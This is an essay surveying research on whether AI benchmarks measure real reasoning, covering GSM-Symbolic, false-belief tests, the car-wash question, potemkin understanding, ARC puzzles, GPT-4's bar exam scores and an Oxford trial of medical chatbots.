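GSM8K, a benchmark of elementary-school word problems, has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on its questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and ran 25 models on all of them. Every prompt included eight solved problems as examples.

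They also changed the problems in two other ways. First, they added clauses that affect the solution. A question about a phone call whose price drops after 10 minutes gained a second drop after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Second, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, like the remark about five smaller kiwis in Mitchell's example.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
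|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a question is the purest test of recall, because the reasoning stays the same. These changes lowered the small models' scores by a few points but did not lower GPT-4o's. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect data contamination, because 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions.

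Researchers dispute even these small drops. To test their significance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared a model's 50 scores with its one score on the original questions, and treated that one score as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the original 100 questions are a sample too. A model that can solve 82 percent of such questions will solve 88 or more out of 100 by luck about one time in thirteen, which is the size of the gap for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant on these assumptions.

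They reply that luck should not matter, because someone who understands a simple sum gets it right whatever names it uses. They conclude that a model that solves some versions and fails others has not fully understood the problem. They admit that people also make mistakes, but say they very rarely do so on sums this easy. That may be true, but they tested no people, so the human standard they hold the models to is an assumption.

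The relevant clauses make the problem harder for anyone, so they provide little evidence about recall. The drop in accuracy for the irrelevant clause is far too large to depend on the choice of statistical test, but it is harder to interpret. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. In school problems, "but five of them were" usually means that something should be subtracted, so the models may have been following a pattern from their training data.

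The researchers put eight solved versions of the same question into the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. This made almost no difference for several models, though some weaker models improved a lot. If the models had lacked the method, the examples should have helped, so the errors came mostly from failing to recognize that the clause didn't matter.

That judgment is not always obvious. In one problem, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items. Many people would wonder why the donation was mentioned. Around 1980, teachers in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most worked out an age from the two numbers. Errors on other items are harder to excuse. In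 one, the task is to find what a buyer should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year, and o1-preview took 10 percent off.

By 2024, new names and numbers caused the strongest models little trouble. The irrelevant clauses still lowered o1-preview's score by almost 19 points, but it did much better than GPT-4o. Later models have probably closed most of the remaining gap, since the best ones missed very few of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions.

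### False-belief stories

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one type, a character puts an object away and leaves, and somebody moves it while she is gone. The child has to say where the character will look for it. In the other type, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label, and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside.

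Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave both types to 11 language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that the models could not have memorized them. In the version published in 2024, each story also came with control versions in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds solve.

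Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes that removed the false belief. In one of the original stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so a character who sees only the label should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

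Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios, which an older model had failed (quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). That model, a version of GPT-3.5, solved only a fifth of the tasks under Kosinski's stricter scoring, so the two findings are fairly consistent. GPT-3.5 had probably learned the usual plot, in which the label misleads, and GPT-4 often answered correctly when the plot had changed.

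*Understanding Large Language Models* describes another study in which large models, including GPT-4, passed a harder test using a story about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed on reworded and altered versions of it.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognizing a faux pas, when a speaker unintentionally offends someone. The researchers attributed this to caution, because GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information but usually chose the right explanation when asked which was more likely. The failure did not show that GPT-4 lacked the ability, so Ullman's rule of giving failures more weight would have led to the wrong conclusion.

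Ullman's stories have been public since early 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. If a model passes today, that is weak evidence that the problem is gone. A newly written question is a better test, and one such question became famous in 2026.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking. The question resembles many others about short trips, and walking is good advice for nearly all of them.

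For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested the question on models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single try, 42 models wrongly chose to walk. Over ten tries, five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were wrong every time. GPT-5 was right seven times. Sonar gave the right answer on its single try, but for the absurd reason that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose to drive. That is fewer than one would expect, though they were choosing between two buttons and some may not have been paying much attention.

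Sonar's answer shows why the question alone is a poor test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might say "drive" because the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to say "drive" in general. A tester can distinguish the two by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that said "drive" because the car had to be there should now say "walk".

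Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, each with a minimal edit that reverses the sensible choice. In one, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. That deals with most of the worry about ambiguity. The score, called selectivity, is

S = P(demanding choice when it is needed) − P(demanding choice when it is not needed).

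A model that always chooses to drive scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their agreement determined which items were kept. In tests of July 2026 versions, Claude Opus 4.6 made the demanding choice every time it was needed, but also 18 percent of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, at 0.88.

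So the best models now rarely miss a hidden requirement, and more often assume one that doesn't exist. The exception is the car-wash type of question, where some object has to be at the destination. The ten models averaged 73 percent correct on these questions, compared with 92 percent or more on other types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they correctly chose driving only 46 percent of the time.

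An experiment by Li and colleagues on seven models with public weights gives some idea of what goes wrong. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive", which are positive when "walk" is more likely. For a trip to a coffee shop, the log-odds fell as the distance grew. For the car wash, they fell along a curve of nearly the same shape, only lower. The need for the car acted as one more factor to weigh against the distance, when it should have determined the answer at any distance.

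GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that usually chose to drive. Its preference for walking was already weak, with log-odds of about 0.9 even for coffee 10 meters away. The car wash lowered this by about 2.5, to −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving. If it had started at 5, the same shift would have left it recommending a walk.

This is hard to describe as recall, because nobody had published an answer to the car-wash question for the models to repeat, and many of them plainly have the knowledge it requires. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. They had selected requests that made a strong model fail, so this rate doesn't show how models perform in everyday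 use. They also found that models which had noticed the problem but gone along anyway could often state the relevant fact once the distracting task was removed.

Prompts can help a model use what it knows, or seem to. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model never got the question right on its own, with no added prompt, but it was right 85 percent of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering. Jo did not test a gift-card version, so the prompt may just have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models and found a reliable gain in selectivity, of about four points, in only one of the twelve combinations.

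### People are swayed by content too

Failing a variant of a question does not prove that someone passed the original by recall, because people who can reason also solve one version of a problem and fail another. In a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people don't see that they have to turn over the E and the 7 to check the rule. When the rule is that beer drinkers must be of legal age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer, although the logic is the same.

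Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that language models, like people, show content effects, judging an argument's logic better when its conclusion fits what is generally true. GPT-4's drop from 99 to 83 percent on premises that contradict common sense is the same kind of error. It would be odd to treat that error as proof of recall in a model when we consider it an ordinary bias in people.

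In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with two possible endings. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says the soup gets warmer, which is correct. If the soup is on the table instead, "colder" is the better answer, but people and models both tend to miss it. People averaged 71 percent. People in a second group retook some of the questions they had failed and tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness was not the main cause.

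The researchers also altered the activity of individual units inside models. Units that responded to the particular content of a story mattered more for the human-like answers than units that responded to its abstract structure. They take this as evidence that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. Their claim about people is an inference from similar behavior, since nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain. Some of the stories are also debatable, possibly including the one about the soup on the table.

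Their results make it hard to argue that a system isn't reasoning at all just because it makes a mistake when a detail is changed. They give less support to the human-profile assumption, because the similarity was weaker in the most accurate models. GPT-5.2 got 87 percent of the stories right, 16 percentage points more than the average person. Yet in Wunderlich's test, the same model chose to walk to the car wash ten times out of ten, while most people chose to drive.

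## Defining a concept correctly and failing to apply it

One form of the human-profile assumption is that anyone who can explain a concept can also apply it. Many models that failed the car-wash question plainly had the knowledge it required, which already gives some reason to doubt this.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for the same gap between defining and applying concepts from literature, economics and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. The researchers argue that no human way of understanding the concept would produce this combination of answers.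 They call it potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

### When a short exam is enough

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

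They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each possible example or definition x the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

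So a person who answers every question in S correctly must have the correct interpretation, because those answers rule out all the human mistakes.

Suppose people misunderstand "prime number" in only three ways. Some think every odd number is prime. Some know the rule but count 1 as prime. Others know the rule but exclude 2 because it is even.

| Interpretation | Is 1 prime? | Is 2 prime? | Is 43 prime? |
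|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every odd number is prime | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 is also prime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 is not prime | No | No | Yes |
| No number containing a 4 is prime | No | Yes | No |

The questions about 1 and 2 form a keystone set because each of the three human mistakes leads to a wrong answer on at least one of them, and neither question alone would detect all three. An examiner has no reason to ask about 43, since every person gets it right. But a system that follows the correct rule except for numbers containing a 4 would pass the exam and still classify 43 as not prime.

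If F_l is the set of interpretations that a language model might have, the exam is valid for models when F_l = F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary. Models could misunderstand primes in ways no human would, and the exam would still work as long as each misunderstanding led to a mistake on 1 or 2. In practice, such an exam is hard to write because nobody knows the usual mistakes of models the way teachers know those of students. Adding 43 to the exam would catch this particular mistake, but an examiner would have to know about it first.

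A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95 percent on other questions drawn in the same way, but the score may not predict how well the model does at anything else.

### Testing 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time.

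The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts. In the classification task, a model had to say whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme or whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias. In the generation task, it had to produce an example that met extra conditions. In the editing task, it had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

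After a correct definition, the models failed 40 percent of the generation tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. The published rate for classification is 0.55, but the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1. The models actually got about 28 percent of those questions wrong, where guessing would get 50 percent wrong. With the doubling removed, the error rates of the seven models ranged as follows:

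| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20–33% | 17–67% | 25–58% |
| Game theory | 9–27% | 22–100% | 31–51% |
| Psychological biases | 31–41% | 0–27% | 0–64% |

The models were fairly good at recognizing examples in game theory but often terrible at producing them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. A general inability to apply definitions would not produce this pattern. The tasks explain some of it. A model asked to illustrate a bias can choose an obvious case, but the Reddit posts it had to classify were messy, and the right answer was whatever most of three psychologists thought. In game theory, the extra conditions could be demanding. One task was to invent a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose between two actions at random with exactly the specified probabilities. Many students who can define that kind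 of equilibrium would have trouble constructing such a game.

The samples are also small, since each model produced at most a dozen examples per domain. The two models that failed every generation task in game theory had no more than nine such tasks.

A single correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer tests, in which a model had to classify some examples correctly as well. Passing these was only modestly better evidence that the model understood the concept. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and even a model that is right 95 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

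### Disagreeing with its own examples

A model that makes mistakes might have a consistent but wrong interpretation, like the rule about the digit 4, or it might have no consistent interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own work in a new conversation and asked whether each item was an example of the concept. A model with a consistent misunderstanding would classify each item the same way both times.

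The models contradicted their own answers 11 percent of the time on average, again with the doubling removed. GPT-4o did so 32 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 was no more consistent than chance on game theory. Reasoning models had lower rates: 8 percent for o1-mini, 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and between 1 and 2 percent for o3-mini.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the extra conditions caused many of the failures in the main test. In game theory, it classified 91 percent of other people's examples correctly and agreed with itself on 96 percent of its own. So it could probably produce correct examples when the request was simple, but it failed 63 percent of the generation tasks that came with conditions.

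The researchers also devised a test that needs no human grading. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, they had it write five related questions, answer them, write a version of each answer with a subtle error, and then grade the answers. The models' grades were wrong, or conflicted with their own answers, 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that rejects its own answer must have been wrong either when it answered or when it graded, and the test misses cases where it was wrong both times. But the researchers told the models to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so a model could reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation. A model could also fail to write a convincing error.

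Reasoning models did no better on this test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 25 percent, compared with 19 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Recognizing a haiku and finding a subtle error in an argument may be different skills.

### Producing and judging

People can usually judge good work before they can produce it. Most readers can tell a gripping novel from a dull one, but few could write a novel. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that models are different because developers train them directly to produce expert-like text. A model might therefore write better than a person but understand the result less well than that person would.

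"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarizing an article. Each task had two versions, one that required writing the answer and one that required picking it from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing the answer and worse at picking it. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both conditions.

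West and colleagues also questioned the models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Here the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own stories almost perfectly, which seems reasonable for short texts. In the comparison of writing and picking answers, different people did the writing and the picking, so the study doesn't show how the two skills go together in one person.

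More recent work has found a similar gap in much stronger models. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes tests in which models judged solutions to math problems that reached the right answer despite a trivial flaw in the reasoning. Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, rated such solutions flawless between 17 and 48 percent of the time. The models often judged a solution by solving the problem themselves, which works well for catching wrong answers but misses flawed reasoning when the answer is right. The gap is a practical problem wherever developers use one model to check another's reasoning.

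Judging isn't always harder for models, though. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models, like people, were better at checking a fact than at producing it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also succeed by applying a rule other than the one the test was designed to measure. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet created in 2019, consists of puzzles that show a few colored grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

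In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, gave the 480 puzzles to three reasoning models and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each color. OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 percent of the puzzles when it could run code, compared with 73 percent for people.

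In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colors that appeared least often, sorted them by the digits that labeled them and took the second smallest. This rule fit all the examples and gave the right answer, although the digits were arbitrary. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The share was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 percent for people.

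The comparison with people has weaknesses. People saw colored pictures, so they had no digits to sort. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If many of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be much closer to the models' figures. And a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, though the two matched in more than 90 percent of the cases the team checked.

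An unintended rule becomes a problem when it stops working, but marking a model down merely for thinking differently from people would be unfair. In puzzles about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape as the one with the fewest visible cells for its size. This rule worked in every example because the shapes on top covered part of the bottom one, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered.

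When the models received pictures instead of numbers, accuracy understated their understanding of the rules rather than overstating it. The model o3 solved 29 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 percent, and Gemini solved 6 percent but stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so they could state the right rule and still get the answer wrong.

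### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used 400 of the original ARC puzzles to test for potemkin understanding in five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge five examples, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backward from a result to a possible starting grid.

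The models solved between 63 and 89 percent of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 percent. As the researchers point out, much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85 percent of the time will pass all five only 44 percent of the time. The models passed all five more often than the same calculation would give for their separate scores, presumably because some puzzles are easier than others in every respect.

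To see whether the variety of tests mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least one of five different tests 25.5 percent of the time, and failed at least once in five repeats of the same test 20.2 percent of the time. So most of these failures would have appeared without changing the task. They look more like unreliability than an inability to carry a rule from one use to another.

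The researchers put more weight on another result, which they take as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the mistake matched the program only 21 percent of the time. But a wrong answer is unlikely to match a correct program, so the figure was almost certain to be low. The result shows that models make mistakes after stating a rule correctly, but not how often.

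On 50 new puzzles the team designed, every model's score for passing all five tests fell to between 1 and 8 percent. The models mostly failed to state the rule in the first place, since only 6 to 25 percent of their programs were correct. No outside group of people took the five tests. Most models had little time to reason, so their best performance may be considerably higher.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found the same mixture of ability and unreliability in open-weight models. They created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model solved 63 percent of the grids, but all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1 percent of the puzzles, so it evidently had a dependable rule for some of them. Puzzles that required the same operation,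 such as moving or recoloring objects, produced similar activity inside the models even when the puzzles looked quite different. Puzzles about the same broader concept, such as "inside and outside", were less likely to do so. The models had formed general categories, but these only partly matched the concepts the puzzles' designers had in mind.

### What a failure shows about understanding

People also break rules they can state. According to a well-known story, the great mathematician Alexander Grothendieck once offered 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions without being able to use them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. Its author nevertheless guesses that people would fail less often than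 the models did. The post's criticism of the doubled error rates is partly fair, but it also halves the rates for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

The lack of a human comparison matters because the formal definition is strict. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation differs from the correct one anywhere, so a single wrong answer is enough. By that standard, mistaking 57 for a prime would mean that Grothendieck didn't understand prime numbers. The definition doesn't allow for slips, because it treats an interpretation as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. Models that disagree with their own examples don't have such a function. Their mistakes therefore look more like unreliable use of a correct rule than like the strange but consistent rule about the digit 4.

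*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) describes tests in which models played sellers who compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30 percent of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. This failure is too regular to be a slip, and it suggests that the model had learned at most how to describe the strategy. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of five conditions it carried out the right strategy as often as it described it. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested AI agents in the video game Minecraft, reports that the gap in applying knowledge is "rapidly shrinking" among the strongest models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the original 32-concept test on the models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much of that gap remains.

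A correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, because the models in the study defined nearly everything correctly and still made many mistakes. Those mistakes don't prove that the models lacked the concepts. A model that classifies 91 percent of game theory examples correctly has learned a good deal about game theory, even if it can't construct every game on request. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on how reliable one expects understanding to be. An employer can leave that question open and test the model on the work itself, which is also safer than relying on a bar or medical exam the model has passed.

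## Professional exams as evidence of professional ability

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. A law graduate with GPT-4's score could expect job offers, so people soon speculated about what the result meant for lawyers.

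OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave results for more than thirty exams, and the mix of scores would be very strange for a human graduate. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admission test, but only about the 54th on the writing part. It did better than nearly all the semifinalists in a biology olympiad but worse than 95 percent of the competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest website. In mathematics, it scored 60 out of 150 on a contest for high school students but only 30 on the easier version for younger students, about the score expected from random guessing.

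### The comparison group

The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other legal writing. GPT-4 scored 298, and most states that use the exam require 270 to pass. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its percentile for GPT-4 came from. The researchers who ran the simulated exam relied on a chart of Illinois scores from February 2019.

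Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, objected that most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so GPT-4 had beaten an unusually weak group. He recalculated its percentile against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
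| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The estimate drops between them because the last row leaves out people who failed. If 30 of every 100 first-time test takers score below the passing score of 270 and 62 score below GPT-4's 298, then 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46 percent, score lower than GPT-4.

The essay figures are the least certain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric or training as bar examiners, and compared its answers with published examples of good ones. If they were too generous by nine points, GPT-4's essays would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed. The multiple-choice score is more reliable. When Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 75.7 percent in the original test. But it got 70.9 percent when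 the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when the prompt included sample questions with explanations. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed, and an error in the essay grades would have to be very large to change that. Most readers wanted to know how GPT-4 compares with lawyers, and the natural comparison group for that is people who passed. Compared with them, GPT-4 was average overall but did poorly on the essays, and writing is closer to lawyers' daily work than answering multiple-choice questions is.

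### Contamination and construct validity

A better comparison group doesn't help if the exam measures something different in a model than in a person. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 AI Snake Oil post by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave two reasons to think that professional exams do measure something different.

The first is data contamination. The clearest evidence is the gap Mitchell mentions between GPT-4's results on older and newer programming problems. Horace He, a software engineer, found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor traced the change to September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before September 5, but none after September 12. The problems can't have become much harder within a week, so GPT-4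 must have memorized at least parts of the earlier solutions.

OpenAI checked its exams for contamination. It scored each exam with and without the questions it found in the training data, and reported the lower score. To find these questions, it took three random 50-character fragments from each question and searched the training data for exact matches. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method superficial because it can miss a copy with different names and numbers. For example, if only a third of the possible fragments still matched the altered copy, all three samples would miss it about 30 percent of the time, or (2/3)³.

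Contamination probably explains little of the bar exam result, however. According to a footnote in the post, that exam was apparently new, unlike most of the exams OpenAI used.

The second objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure, and would hold even if the exam questions had never appeared in any model's training data. States rely on an exam to license lawyers because people who can answer the questions have usually acquired other abilities that lawyers need, such as reading a contract closely or noticing which facts matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a language model can do well with much shallower reasoning, because it has trained on so many similar questions. They add that professional exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and neglect practical skills that are harder to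 test. This objection extends to a whole profession the worry behind the formal condition that a model's possible misunderstandings must match those of people.

OpenAI's own results support the objection. GPT-4's base model did as well on multiple-choice exam questions as the version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version would have been far more useful to anyone who wanted a letter drafted, so the exams didn't measure a difference that matters a lot at work.

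A licensing exam also comes at the start of a career. Newly qualified lawyers make many mistakes, and firms supervise them for years while they learn. A good result predicts, in part, how well someone will do after that experience. OpenAI listed "does not learn from experience" among GPT-4's limitations, so this part of the prediction had no basis for GPT-4.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that researchers should study how well professionals work with the help of AI instead of comparing models with professionals. That was sensible advice in 2023, but their subtitle goes too far in calling human benchmarks "meaningless for bots". GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on most of the exams, and when people compared the two models' answers to ordinary requests, they preferred GPT-4's 70 percent of the time. The exams ranked the two models correctly, though they were weak evidence of how well either would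 do in a law office.

### Medical knowledge in conversation

Medicine allows a more direct check, because researchers have tested the same models on exam questions and in conversations with people who need advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

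Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

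The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action at most 44.2 percent of the time. They chose actions no better than the control group did and were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using models named one, a little under half of the control group would.

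Some of the gap between exam and practice appeared even when the models were tested without participants. Models of this kind do very well on medical licensing questions, but these three chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time when given the full scenario.

The rest of the loss happened in two steps, which are easiest to see in the figures for relevant conditions:

| Model | Named when given the full scenario | Mentioned in conversation with a participant |
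|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

First, participants often didn't give the models enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned additional symptoms later. Second, participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

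These failures were partly due to the models. A doctor doesn't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, and asks about them. Medical schools teach students to take a patient's history as well as the facts that licensing exams cover, so doctors learn both, but these models evidently had the knowledge without the ability to take a history. The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with missing information. For example, two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

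But the trial does not show that the models lacked medical knowledge, since they named the right conditions when given all the facts. It also can't show how real patients would behave, because the participants were role-playing. Someone pretending to have a headache can't notice a stiff neck, and has less reason to read the advice carefully. The control group was role-playing too, so the comparison between the groups is fair, but the role-play may partly explain the low scores overall. The trial also had no group that spoke to a doctor, so it can't show how much better a human adviser would have done.

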